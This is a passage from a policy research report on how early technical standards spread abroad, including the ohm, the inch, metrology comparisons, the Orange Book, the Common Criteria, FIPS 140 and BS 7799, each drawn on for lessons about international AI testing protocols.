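| Emulation | It follows a country it admires, or wants to look like a responsible state | Adoption comes before any results, and the copy may include parts that don't suit local needs |

American pressure on the EU is a fairly clear attempt at coercion. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that relief from US steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further changes to their digital rules.

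Learning and emulation are harder to tell apart, because an official who copied a guide out of admiration will probably still say that it works. The date of adoption can help. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly distinguish countries that imitate an EU law before anyone knows its results from countries that adopt it after seeing good ones. The Network was citing NIST's guide while it was still a draft, which seems too early to have learned much from results. This may not be emulation either, since the United States belongs to the Network and could have brought its own draft to the group.

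Two governments facing the same problem may also write similar rules independently. Siegmann and Anderljung concede that this is difficult to distinguish from EU influence. To tell the two apart, an investigator would want drafts, meeting records and interviews as well as the finished texts.

### When being first matters more than being large

Newman and Posner's distinction between market size and regulatory capacity is useful for judging when an early start should help. Regulatory capacity is the ability to write rules, spot breaches and punish them. The United States has a large cosmetics market but few institutions with authority over it, so its regulators have little influence on cosmetics rules elsewhere. The EU shaped international debates about internet privacy partly because the United States had no comparable regulator.

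Their scheme predicts a great power's strategy from the gap in capacity between it and its rival, and from how many international institutions cover the subject:

| | Few international institutions | Many international institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap in capacity | The stronger power exports its own rules | The stronger power moves first and sets the agenda |
| Roughly equal capacity | Each power recognises the other's rules | Each power builds a coalition |

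Newman and Posner reached these predictions mainly by deduction, and the predictions cover what a regulator will try, not whether it will succeed. Still, together with Büthe and Mattli's work, they suggest when a small country could benefit from being first. Other governments must lack the expertise to produce a rival standard quickly. There must also be an international forum where early decisions are hard to reverse, and the country must be able to take part in it from the start with an agreed position.

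The advantage can disappear when others catch up. For decades the United States made foreign companies on its stock markets reconcile their accounts with American rules. In 2007 it agreed to accept accounts prepared under international standards, after the EU had adopted those standards and built up comparable powers.

The UK has a much smaller market than the United States, but AISI has a far larger budget than its American counterpart. This could give Britain an advantage in AI testing capacity that doesn't depend on its number of consumers. Britain can use that advantage in the Network, although the Network's joint guidance should be easier to revise than an ISO standard.

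In the payoff table, countries adopt another's standard only if they also value a shared method more than their own, which seems more likely for a testing protocol than for a threshold. Governments can agree on how to measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack and still disagree about how much ability is too much. A small country that publishes the first threshold is also in a weak position, because a government with a large market can set a different one and make it a condition of selling there.

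## What happened to early units of measurement?

A testing protocol is more like a unit of measurement than like a keyboard. The early histories of the ohm and the inch are well documented, and some parts of each unit's first standard lasted much longer than others.

### The ohm

Telegraph engineers of the 1850s expressed electrical resistance as a length of wire. The British used miles of copper wire, the French kilometres of iron wire and the Germans miles of iron wire, according to the IEEE Milestones Wiki's *Standardisation of the OHM*. Two earlier proposed standards had not caught on. Charles Wheatstone proposed a foot of copper wire weighing 100 grains in 1843, and Moritz Jacobi sent copies of his own standard wire to other physicists in 1848.

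In 1860, the German engineer Werner von Siemens proposed a better unit, the resistance of a column of pure mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section at 0 °C. Mercury is easy to purify, so any laboratory could in principle make the unit from the published description alone.

Britain came later, in 1861, when the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee at the urging of the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. *Units and Standards* (Hunt, 2020) explains that the telegraph industry was demanding agreed standards, without which it was almost impossible to extend accurate electrical knowledge beyond a single testing room. The committee wanted a unit that fitted the existing units of length, mass, time and energy, so that engineers could calculate power from resistance without conversion factors. It chose the "absolute" system, in which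 resistance has the dimensions of a velocity. One metre per second was far too small a resistance for telegraph work, so the committee multiplied it by 10⁷. A mile of ordinary telegraph wire had a resistance of about ten of the resulting units.

But somebody had to find out by experiment how much wire had that resistance. In 1863 Fleeming Jenkin, the committee's secretary, spun a coil around a suspended magnet while James Clerk Maxwell took the readings. The committee adjusted other coils to match the result and issued its official standards in February 1865. Jenkin offered boxed copies for £2 10s each, and the committee sent many to laboratories abroad, as Silsbee (1949) describes in *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units*.

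In 1883 Lord Rayleigh and Eleanor Sidgwick reported in *On the specific resistance of mercury* that the coils for the British unit of resistance were 1.35% below their intended value. They still wanted to keep the unit in use for the time being, but thought it important to connect it with Siemens's mercury unit.

An international congress in Paris had already combined the two approaches in 1881. According to an article in *Technikatörténeti szemle* (1978), it kept the British system and the name "ohm" but chose to represent the ohm by a column of mercury with Siemens's cross-section, leaving the exact length for later. A British coil had about the same resistance as 104.9 cm of mercury, but this was only 0.9865 of the intended ohm, so the column needed to be 104.9 ÷ 0.9865, or about 106.3 cm, long. An international commission first settled on 106 cm and called the result the "legal ohm",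 although no government ever legalised it. The Chicago congress of 1893 recognised 106.3 cm as much closer to the intended ohm, and the US Congress passed a law based on its recommendations the next year.

| | British standard (1865) | Siemens's standard (1860) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Ohm" is still in use | "Siemens" now means the unit of conductance, the inverse of resistance |
| Link to other units | Still in use | None |
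| Size | Corrected by 1.35% | Abandoned; about 6% smaller than the ohm |
| Physical form | Wire coils remained as working standards | The mercury column became the official reference until 1948 |

Siemens produced a usable standard of resistance before the British committee did, but his unit lost to the committee's ohm. The committee had defined the ohm separately from the coils that represented it, so when better experiments showed that the coils were wrong, the definition didn't have to change. Siemens had defined his unit as the resistance of a mercury column of a set length, so changing the length would have created a different unit.

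Laboratories eventually abandoned the mercury column too. The Chicago congress had treated the absolute ohm and the mercury ohm as equal, but the new national laboratories could soon measure the difference. The congress had also defined the ohm, the ampere and the volt independently, so Ohm's law would probably have needed an awkward correction factor. A London conference in 1908 solved this by defining only the ohm and the ampere independently, and it gave the practical versions a separate name, the "international" units. On 1 January 1948 laboratories replaced these with absolute units, which the British committee had recommended 85 years earlier.

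### The inch

Until 1893 the United States treated its yard as identical to the British one and attributed any discrepancy to errors in the American copies. It then began deriving the yard from the metre, because its new metre bars were more accurate and more permanent than its yard bars. *A Fundamental Basis for Measurements of Length* (Bearce, 1926) gave the American inch as 25.40005 mm and the British inch as 25.39998 mm.

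The gap was less than three parts in a million, which made no difference to ordinary trade but mattered to toolmakers. Hundreds of factories were making parts accurate to a few ten-thousandths of an inch. They checked those parts with gauges ten times as accurate, and the gauges required standards accurate to a few millionths of an inch.

Those standards were gauge blocks, pieces of hard steel with flat, parallel ends that a machinist can stack to make up a length. The Swedish inventor Carl Edvard Johansson patented sets of them in 1901. When he began making inch sizes to a common standard in 1912, he took the inch as exactly 25.4 mm. This was two parts in a million below the American inch and less than one part in a million above the British, so hardly any customer could have objected. Other makers matched their blocks to his. Henry Ford thought accuracy so important that he bought Johansson's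 company in 1923, according to The Henry Ford's *Johansson Gauge Block Set, 1923*. By 1957 gauge blocks were by far the most widely used precise standards of length in mechanical industry, and cheap enough for the smallest firms, as the foreword to the National Bureau of Standards' *Metrology of Gage Blocks* (1957) put it. (The Bureau is now NIST.)

Official approval came slowly. Representatives of national standards bodies, including the British and American ones, voted for 25.4 mm at a meeting in New York in April 1926. The British body adopted the figure in 1930 and the American one in 1933. The 1959 notice in the National Bureau of Standards' *Refinement of Values for the Yard and the Pound* put it into effect for official American calibrations, 47 years after Johansson's inch blocks went on sale. The national laboratories of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and the United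 Kingdom made the same change alongside the Bureau.

It is hard to tell how much of this Johansson caused. Bearce did not mention Johansson's blocks when he explained why 25.4 was already popular. He thought people used it because it was easy to remember and because it worked with a 127-tooth gear. Five inches of 25.4 mm make exactly 127 mm, so a machinist can cut metric screw threads on a lathe built for inches by adding that gear. Like the blocks, the gear has the ratio built into it, so a machinist who fits one uses 25.4 whether or not he has thought about the law.

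There is better evidence for the blocks' influence on the standard reference temperature. Steel expands when it warms, so a block has its stated length at only one temperature. *20 °C* (Doiron, 2007) reconstructs from old letters how the world settled on one. In 1905 Johansson sent a three-inch block to Washington for calibration. From the reply he worked out that the American measurement would be nearly right if the reference temperature were about 66 °F, and he marked his blocks for the American market accordingly. Nobody else seems to have used 66 °F. Yet when the United States entered the First World War, the army's Ordnance Department proposed it as the standard temperature for gauges, because Johansson's blocks were to be the master references.

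The Bureau of Standards objected and got 68 °F, or 20 °C, instead. An assumption that a supplier had made to satisfy one customer had almost become a national standard. A steel block grows by about 13 parts in a million between 66 and 68 °F, nearly five times the difference between the British and American inches.

The formal standard had less influence than the blocks. In the 1910s the international conference on weights and measures endorsed 0 °C, but few manufacturers work at that temperature, and industry mostly ignored it. The international committee switched to 20 °C in 1931. Later attempts to change the standard, most recently in the early 1990s, failed, mainly because of cost, according to Doiron.

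These cases suggest that a tool can spread a standard among people who never chose it. Workshops bought gauge blocks for their accuracy and got Johansson's inch and reference temperature with them. Software such as Inspect can carry its default settings abroad in the same way. But Johansson's compromise was easy to accept because it changed nobody's inch by more than a few millionths. Defaults in AI testing, such as the number of attempts, can change a result far more.

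A tool does not necessarily spread the standard of its maker's country. Sweden used the metric system, but its best-known toolmaker helped settle a disagreement between two other countries.

When other users switched to a new foot in 1959, American surveyors kept the 1893 foot because switching would have meant readjusting the country's basic survey networks. The old foot is longer by only two parts in a million, but a survey coordinate of two million feet would have shifted by four feet. The official notice provided for a change whenever it became "desirable and expedient", and NIST retired the old foot at the start of 2023. This is a fairly pure case of lock-in, because the accumulated data kept the old foot in use.

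### How metrology institutes compare results

Countries can get measurements that agree without using the same instruments or trusting a single laboratory. The Metre Convention, which seventeen states signed in Paris in 1875, created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) and a committee to supervise it, the CIPM. The Bureau kept the official metre bar in an underground vault with three locks, and its director, the French archives and the committee's president in Berlin held the keys. Member countries received near-identical copies and could send them back for checking. The American copy, bar No. 27, seemed to have changed slightly in 1903, but later work traced the discrepancy to another bar used in the comparison and a wrong temperature coefficient.

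Scientists settled the value of the ohm in a similar way in 1910, when British, French and German scientists brought their standard resistors to Washington. The British and German ohms differed by ten parts in a million. The committee recommended the mean, which was five parts in a million from each, so neither country had to accept the other's value. Countries then had to keep their units in agreement, and Silsbee found that between 1911 and 1948 some countries' electrical units had at times drifted nearly 0.01% from the average.

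The CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement of 1999 turned such exercises into a permanent system. In "key comparisons", institutes measure the same object, or closely matched ones, and report a result and its uncertainty. The organisers calculate a reference value from the results. Each institute's degree of equivalence consists of the difference between its result and the reference value, and the uncertainty of that difference, normally at a 95% level of confidence.

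Suppose three institutes measure the same gauge block, which is nominally 100 mm long, and each gives its result a standard uncertainty of 15 nanometres (nm). If their errors are independent and the reference value is the simple mean, it is 70 nm above 100 mm:

| Institute | Result above 100 mm | Difference from reference | Uncertainty of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 nm | −20 nm | ±24 nm |
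| B | 60 nm | −10 nm | ±24 nm |
| C | 100 nm | +30 nm | ±24 nm |

The last column is 2 × 15 × √(1 − 1/3). The 2 gives roughly 95% confidence, and the square root accounts for each institute's own result being part of the mean. A and B are consistent with the reference value, but C is not, so C has probably missed a source of error. It can look for the error or report a larger uncertainty, but it does not have to buy A's equipment.

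The BIPM publishes the results in a database, along with the measurement services that other institutes have reviewed. A regulator who receives a foreign calibration certificate can look up how well the issuing institute performs. This lets metrology work without one dominant laboratory, but it still needs an agreed unit, and all three institutes in the example had already agreed on what a metre is.

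### Could AI tests be compared in this way?

A key comparison needs a stable object and an agreed quantity. A downloadable AI model is in one respect a better object than a steel block, because institutes can copy its file exactly. Its answers can still vary, since models usually generate text partly at random and different hardware can produce slightly different numerical results. A model that runs only on its developer's computers is less suitable, because the developer may update or withdraw it between two institutes' tests.

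Because individual resistors were unstable, the Bureau of Standards maintained the ohm with a group of them, assumed that their average stayed constant between checks, and dropped any resistor that changed markedly more than the others. Safety institutes could keep a set of downloadable models as a similar reference. If every model's score rose after a software update, the testers would suspect the software.

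Defining the quantity is the harder problem. A resistor under specified conditions has one resistance, whichever sound method a laboratory uses. "Ability to help with a cyberattack" has no such definition, and the score depends on the tasks, the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. If one institute reports 30% and another 83% because they allowed different numbers of attempts, both can be right. Taking the mean, as the committee did with the ohm in 1910, would give 56.5%, which is not an accurate score for either test.

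Electrical measurement once had a milder version of this trouble. The 1908 conference defined the ampere by the rate at which a current deposits silver in an instrument called a voltameter. The scientists in Washington found that voltameters with filter paper around one electrode gave deposits about 150 parts in a million heavier than others. They declined to complete the official instructions until further experiments explained such differences. Physicists also had an independent check, because they could measure current through mechanical forces. AI testers have few independent checks on whether a test score reflects what a model could do in the world.

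Institutes can partly avoid this problem by agreeing on a protocol and comparing their scores on it, roughly as safety institutes do in joint tests. Matching scores would show that they can all run the test properly, but not that it measures the ability they care about, since they might all be making the same mistake.

Metrology institutes have begun to work on AI, often on narrower tasks where the right answer is easier to define. In 2020 PTB, the German institute, released PTB-XL, a public collection of more than 21,000 ten-second heart recordings with cardiologists' annotations, which developers can use to train and test diagnostic software. The recordings do not change, and everyone can score software against the same annotations, though cardiologists can be wrong. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) studies the uncertainty of machine-learning results. In 2022 it helped launch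 the AI Standards Hub with the Alan Turing Institute and the British Standards Institution, the national body that votes in ISO.

LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, is closer to the safety institutes. In 2021 it began certifying the processes companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI systems. It is also a member body of INESIA, the institute for AI evaluation and security that France set up in 2025. The American testing center is likewise linked to a national metrology institute, since it is part of NIST.

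## What happened to the first government criteria for testing computer security?

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for testing the security of commercial computer systems. This testing program is probably the closest precedent for government testing of AI, because a government agency examined and graded private companies' products. The United States published its criteria about six years before European governments published theirs, but later merged them with the European and Canadian criteria. A narrower American standard for encryption products became an international standard with much less change, and the United States has since adopted the international version.

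### The Orange Book

Around 1970, American military agencies wanted to share large computers among many users, some of whom weren't allowed to see everything stored on them. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Military Airlift Command, which ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission. It wanted users without security clearance to keep working on the same machine. An expert panel had just concluded that no available technology could do this safely. The Department of Defense first paid contractors to develop special secure systems, but in the late 1970s it began to write criteria that ordinary computer makers could meet in their own products.

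The first edition of the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, appeared on 15 August 1983, and the department adopted it as a standard with a few changes in December 1985, according to FAS's *The Rainbow Books*.

The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), did the testing. Its teams studied a product's design and documents, ran the product and tried to break into it. Products that passed went on an official list with their grade.

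The grades depended partly on who controlled access to files. Discretionary control lets users decide whom to share their files with. Under mandatory control, the system labels files and users with levels such as Secret and Top Secret, and users cannot override the labels. A program handling Top Secret data cannot copy that data into a Secret file, even if the person running the program wants it to.

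The table lists the seven classes, with the equivalents that European governments later gave for them.

| Orange Book class | What the class required | European functions | European assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the product had little or no security | None | E0 |
| C1 | Discretionary control | F-C1 | E1 |
| C2 | Finer discretionary control, with records of what users did | F-C2 | E2 |
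| B1 | Labels and mandatory control | F-B1 | E3 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules and a more carefully structured system | F-B2 | E4 |
| B3 | High resistance to penetration | F-B3 | E5 |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with formal verification of the design | F-B3 | E6 |

Each class combined security functions (the protections a product offers) with assurance (the grounds for believing they work). The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) illustrates the difference with two picnic tables that look identical, but only one is made of treated timber.

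Combining the two made the grades simple to use. A buyer could ask for "C2", manufacturers had only a few targets, and evaluators gained experience from many similar products. But a product received no credit for anything outside its class. A company that built strong protection against unauthorised changes to financial records, which many businesses needed more than military secrecy, could not get a higher grade for it.

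### How the grades worked in practice

Computer makers had helped develop the criteria and thought they knew what the evaluators would want. An early draft named IBM's RACF security software as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 RACF received only C1. People at the time blamed the lower rating on a missing safeguard, which would have kept data left over from deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought the safeguard would slow the system too much, although a competing product had it and received C2.

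Other disputes arose because the final text gave no examples of products for each class. Evaluators and manufacturers argued, for example, over whether the requirement to control access to "named objects" covered the channels that programs use to communicate. The online forum where they debated such questions accumulated more than 2,500 entries. The Orange Book required little documentation for C2 and B1 products, but evaluators began to demand detailed design documents. Companies hired people to write these documents, which their own engineers did not use.

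Much of the protocol therefore existed only in the evaluators' interpretations. A foreign laboratory with a copy of the Orange Book could not have been sure of giving the same grades as they did.

Demand for the higher classes was also low. The center had expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up, but by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and in a Navy experiment with military email, a system based on them proved almost unusable. A 1987 policy, promoted under the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994. Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, of which 32 were at C2 and only four at A1.

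By the end of 1990 the center had completed only 20 evaluations. The Orange Book was well known, but it did not yet have the large base of users that makes a first standard hard to replace.

### Why Europe wrote its own criteria

European manufacturers could not get an Orange Book grade because the center interpreted its charter as excluding foreign companies' products. The National Research Council concluded that this refusal had encouraged other countries to develop their own criteria. Newman and Posner's condition for a lasting lead is that other governments lack the expertise to write a rival standard, and this did not hold for long.

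The Orange Book's content was also a problem. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC, observed that the Orange Book matched US Department of Defense policy, which mainly aimed to keep classified information secret. European governments also wanted to test whether a system prevented unauthorised changes to data and stayed available when needed. *Harmonised Criteria for the Security Evaluation of IT Systems and Products* (Casey, Brouwer and colleagues, 1990) presented ITSEC as suitable for both government and commercial use.

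Britain, Germany and France had each been working on national criteria. With the Netherlands, they combined this work in a draft, which drew hundreds of comments in 1990. The four countries issued version 1.2 in June 1991. One aim was to prevent new trade barriers within Europe, according to a British leaflet, *Security Evaluation For IT Products*.

ITSEC separated functions from assurance. The sponsor of an evaluation, usually the manufacturer, listed the product's security functions and chose a level of assurance from E1 to E6. A product that failed received E0. A bank could therefore ask for the functions of C2 with the deeper examination of E4, a combination the Orange Book had no grade for. ITSEC also offered ten ready-made sets of functions. Five followed the Orange Book, and the others covered needs such as availability and the protection of data sent over networks.

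The Orange Book spread to Europe as part of its rival, ITSEC, which the Europeans were careful to keep compatible with it. In most cases, a product designed for both schemes that passed ITSEC with F-C2 and E2 should also have passed the American test for C2. The European labels kept the American letters and numbers, which is good evidence of copying because those letters and numbers are arbitrary.

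Canada also wrote its own criteria, and its draft graded protection against unauthorised changes and loss of availability on separate scales. American companies with large foreign sales now faced paying to have their products tested twice. Governments could avoid this by accepting one another's results, but American officials told the National Research Council that this might be possible only for the lower grades, perhaps up to B1. They seem to have been reluctant to rely on foreign testers for systems that would protect military secrets.

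### The Common Criteria

The United States first drafted a replacement called the Federal Criteria, an attempt to combine the Orange Book with the European and Canadian work. It then joined the other countries in writing a single set, the Common Criteria. The *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* list an editorial board of two Americans and one member each from Britain, Canada, France and Germany. The Dutch government was also a sponsor. Version 1.0 came out in January 1996 and version 2.0 in May 1998, and ISO and IEC then published the text as ISO/IEC 15408. The governments licensed their text to ISO and IEC but kept the right to change it as they saw fit, according to a notice on the Common Criteria Portal.

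An evaluation under the Common Criteria starts with a security target, a document that describes the product's security functions and the threats they are meant to counter. The manufacturer can write its own or follow a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for a type of product such as firewalls. The manufacturer also selects one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), ranging from EAL1, which consists mainly of checking that the functions work as described, to EAL7, which requires formal verification of the design. A laboratory then tests the product against its security target.

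A certificate therefore covers less than many buyers might assume. It shows that the product met the claims in its security target, but those claims may not address the threat a particular buyer is worried about.

The shared criteria made it easier for governments to accept one another's certificates. The United States, Canada, France, Germany and the UK signed the first agreement to do so in October 1998, and a wider one followed in 2000. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's auditor, explains that a company whose product passed in one member country could sell it in the others without another evaluation. There were 22 members by February 2006 and 31 by February 2023, according to NSA (2023). Some members run their own evaluations, while others, such as Cyprus, which joined in 2025, only accept certificates.

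The original agreement covered EAL1 to EAL4. GAO noted that the NSA itself had to test any part of a product that claimed more than EAL4. This is close to the limit American officials described in 1991. Metrology institutes can check each other by measuring the same object, but confidence in a security evaluation depends much more on the evaluators' judgment.

### What survived of the Orange Book

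Later schemes kept the basic idea of having an independent body test commercial products against published government criteria and report the result on a scale. Classes C2 and B1 also survived as optional profiles. In 2006, two of the companies GAO visited had tested products against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which kept the name of class C2.

The combined grades disappeared, and so did the expectation that most products would eventually have mandatory controls. Accredited commercial laboratories also took over most American evaluations, and manufacturers paid them. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA and NIST set up in 1997, reviewed the laboratories' work.

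It is less clear how much the Orange Book improved security. Features that C2 required are now common in operating systems, but Lipner thinks manufacturers might have added them anyway. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its publication and later worked at Microsoft, thinks its costs outweighed its benefits, mainly because government customers were too small a market to change how companies built their products.

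### Cost, delay and paperwork

The Common Criteria kept many of the Orange Book's practical problems. In *Common Criteria*, Shostack quotes a defender of the scheme who said that an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, and that an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. Laboratories told GAO that companies needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin.

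Vendors often released new versions of a product faster than they could be certified. Of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten told GAO that the listed products were not the latest versions. A Cisco manager complained in FCW's *GAO* (2006) that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. This would be a worse problem for AI, where a developer may replace a model within months.

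Fifteen of the 18 agencies reported benefits from the scheme, most often help with purchasing decisions. NIAP officials said that evaluators found flaws in nearly all products and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven companies GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed products. Even Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist and one of the scheme's main critics, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the scheme was sound but not worth its cost.

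None of this shows that certified products were harder to attack. A manufacturer could remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. NIAP had not collected data on flaws and fixes, partly because the laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. Independent researchers began publicising security holes in commercial software in the late 1990s, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better than others. Safety institutes that test models under confidential agreements could have the same difficulty proving that their work is useful.

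### Narrower recognition and a European scheme

In March 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It switched to narrow tests of specified features, abandoning the kind of evaluation the Orange Book was written for.

The members of the recognition arrangement also narrowed its scope that year. Governments had found foreign results easier to trust when the tests were more tightly specified. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, members now recognize certificates up to EAL4 only if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, which an international group of specialists writes for a type of product. Otherwise, they treat any certificate above EAL2 as if it were EAL2.

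The EU has kept the Common Criteria but built its own certification scheme, EUCC, around them. EUCC's legal basis is a 2019 regulation (Product Compliance Institute, *EU*, 2024). According to atsec's *One year of EUCC*, the older national schemes in the EU have not been able to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. Accredited and authorised private companies can issue EUCC certificates, and atsec's certification body may do so up to EAL5.

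Two entries in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a database of certificates, show how differently countries now use the standard. In May 2026 France certified software for identity documents at a level above EAL5, with a certificate valid for five years. A few days later the United States certified software for Juniper network switches at EAL1, for two years. The common standard has left room for countries to choose how deeply to test, though the two products are too different for the gap to show that French testers are stricter.

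### FIPS 140, the standard that came back

Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140 is the US standard for testing cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect the secret keys. The US and Canadian governments use products that have passed its tests. From July 2002, US policy required commercial products that used cryptography in national security systems to be certified against the second version, FIPS 140-2.

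Work on a third version began in 2005. Rycombe Consulting's *FIPS 140-3 summary* recounts that the American draft lay dormant for so long that ISO picked it up and developed it into an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, in 2012. In 2019 the United States issued FIPS 140-3, which refers to the ISO/IEC text for its requirements. NIST found few major changes to the technical requirements. The main changes were in how NIST ran the testing programme, since it now had to work with standards maintained by an international body.

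NIST kept some control. The Federal Register notice (2019) allows it to update, replace or add to the international requirements through its own publications. It has also continued to influence the international text. New editions of the two ISO/IEC standards came out in 2025, and atsec's *Exciting News* credits feedback from the American programme's staff, testing laboratories and manufacturers.

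### Why the two standards fared differently

For both standards, US agencies had to buy tested products, so government purchasing does not explain the difference. But the C2 requirement came only in 1987, when few products had a grade and European governments would soon have their own criteria.

A better explanation is how much each standard depended on its home country's policy. The Orange Book's higher classes were designed for customers who wanted to protect secrets the way the US military did. A French bank or a British ministry could reasonably want something else. FIPS 140 had a narrower scope, encryption devices, and most governments want these to use sound methods and keep their keys secret.

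International work also had a different starting point. The Common Criteria had to reconcile several existing sets of criteria, each backed by a government. According to Rycombe, ISO's work on cryptographic modules started from an American draft, so other countries were amending American work instead of defending their own.

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered more, but both fit the idea that a testing protocol spreads more easily than a threshold. An AI grade that combined a protocol with a threshold would resemble an Orange Book class, and other countries might copy the test but write their own grades.

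## How did voluntary cybersecurity frameworks spread abroad?

American agencies had to buy products that met the Orange Book or FIPS 140, which gave foreign manufacturers a reason to take an interest in those standards. Other national cybersecurity documents have spread abroad even though they were voluntary at first. Most of them set out what an organisation or manufacturer should do about security and leave the testing to someone else.

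| Document | Written by | Main route abroad | Time taken | Best evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 7799 (UK, 1995) | Government, the British Standards Institution and seven companies | ISO and IEC | Nearly 6 years | Counted certificates |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework (US, 2014) | NIST, with industry | Translations and national adaptations | 7 years to the closest ISO/IEC guidance | Foreign policies based on it |
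| Code for consumer connected devices (UK, 2018) | Government | ETSI | About 20 months | National product labels |
| Code for the cyber security of AI (UK, 2025) | Government | ETSI | 11 months | Too early to tell |

### BS 7799

*Resistance and power in a security certification scheme* (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) traces BS 7799 to 1993, when the Department of Trade and Industry, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and seven large British companies began writing a code of practice. The code became a British standard in February 1995. BS 7799 covers how an organisation manages its security, including its staff, buildings and plans for continuing to operate after a disaster, whereas the Common Criteria are used to test products.

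Britain offered the code to ISO and IEC in the summer of 1996 and narrowly lost the vote. Some countries that had supported it used it anyway. Australia and New Zealand replaced the references to British law and issued the text as their own standard, AS/NZS 4444. The Netherlands adopted the code unchanged and had a certification scheme running by early 1997, before Britain did.

In October 1999 Britain submitted a revised version of BS 7799 through the "fast track", in which countries vote on a finished document instead of drafting one together. ISO created this procedure because the normal one can be very slow. The C++ programming language standard took about nine years, according to ACCU's *Life in the Fast Lane*. Quality Digest explains that at least two-thirds of the countries that participate in the committee must vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against.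 BS 7799 passed this time. Delegates approved only eight minor changes, and ISO and IEC published it as ISO/IEC 17799 in December 2000.

Mattli and Büthe found that countries gain influence by taking part before a standard's scope and principles are settled. Under the fast-track procedure, Britain had settled both before the other countries received the draft. SC Media's *ISO 17799* reports that some critics complained the procedure left little opportunity to resolve conflicts with existing standards.

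Japan voted against the draft of ISO/IEC 17799. Its companies didn't want the outside certification that came with BS 7799 in Britain, and its national body thought the text should be a technical report, which carries less authority within ISO, according to METI's *Japan's Information Security Management Policy* (2001). Alicia Clay of NIST, who worked on the ISO committee, said in CIO's *Standards für IT-Sicherheit* that many countries would have been happy with a technical report. American officials found the text too vague. NIST's *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002) says it could not support a certification programme, and the United States pressed for a major revision. Clay said Americans were working on the revision so that US businesses could live with the result.

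Japan's opposition did not last. By March 2001 its economy ministry, METI, planned to make ISO/IEC 17799 a Japanese standard within the year. METI was also about to close its own accreditation scheme for data-processing companies, which had accredited over 200 of them in more than 20 years. The replacement would draw on ISO/IEC 17799 and the certification part of BS 7799. Japan later became one of the countries with the most certificates.

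### The British certificate that failed

A code of practice written as recommendations gives auditors no definite criteria for passing or failing an organisation. BSI therefore published a separate Part 2 in February 1998, which set out the requirements for certification. The British government also wanted a higher-quality certificate than the usual kind, and allocated £1 million to a scheme called c:cure.

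Under c:cure, every auditor had to pass a personal assessment. This made the audits expensive, and companies could get a cheaper, generic certificate for the same standard, BS 7799. Silva and colleagues found that c:cure had issued only ten certificates by July 2000. The scheme closed that October. Abroad, even one country that supported BS 7799 refused to back c:cure because it was proprietary and British.

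Australia had been more enthusiastic. The IT&T Security Forum's October 1999 circular, *New certification Scheme*, called c:cure successful and proposed to build an Australian scheme on it. c:cure awarded three certificates in all of 1999. This looks like emulation rather than learning, since there were no results yet for the Australians to learn from.

The failure of c:cure did little harm to the standard. Part 2 of BS 7799 became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005, ten years after the original code. SC Magazine's *Touchdown for ISO27000* reported that firms with a BS 7799 certificate would need a new one, but the change gave them a certificate with an international name.

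### How many organisations use it?

ISO/IEC 27001 has much better evidence of use than most standards because ISO surveys the number of valid certificates. At the end of 2008, ISO (2009) counted at least 9,246 certificates in 82 countries. The total had reached 19,577 by 2012 (Uwizeyemungu and Poba-Nzaou, *Understanding Information Technology Security Standards Diffusion*). Later ISO surveys found 44,486 in 2020 and 71,549 in 2022. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates, covering 179,877 sites.

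That is roughly a tenfold increase in 16 years. The number is still small compared with the almost 1.5 million certificates in 2024 for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. But the number of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates grew from 1.8% of the ISO 9001 total in 2012 to 6.6% in 2024.

BSI's *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* (2024) gives a far larger figure of over 500,000 certified organisations in 25 years. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys. If certificates last three years and the total grew steadily between the survey years above, certifiers would have issued only about 200,000 certificates in that time, even counting every renewal as a new one. BSI may have added up each year's totals, which would give a figure of about the right size but count the same organisation again every year.

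Certificate counts also leave out much of the use of BS 7799. A bank's security chief told Silva and colleagues that the bank wrote BS 7799 or its equivalent into contracts with its partners and kept a right to audit them, so it didn't need to ask for certificates. Awareness was low in the early years, though. Only a quarter of the 1,000 British organisations surveyed in 1998 had heard of the standard.

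### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

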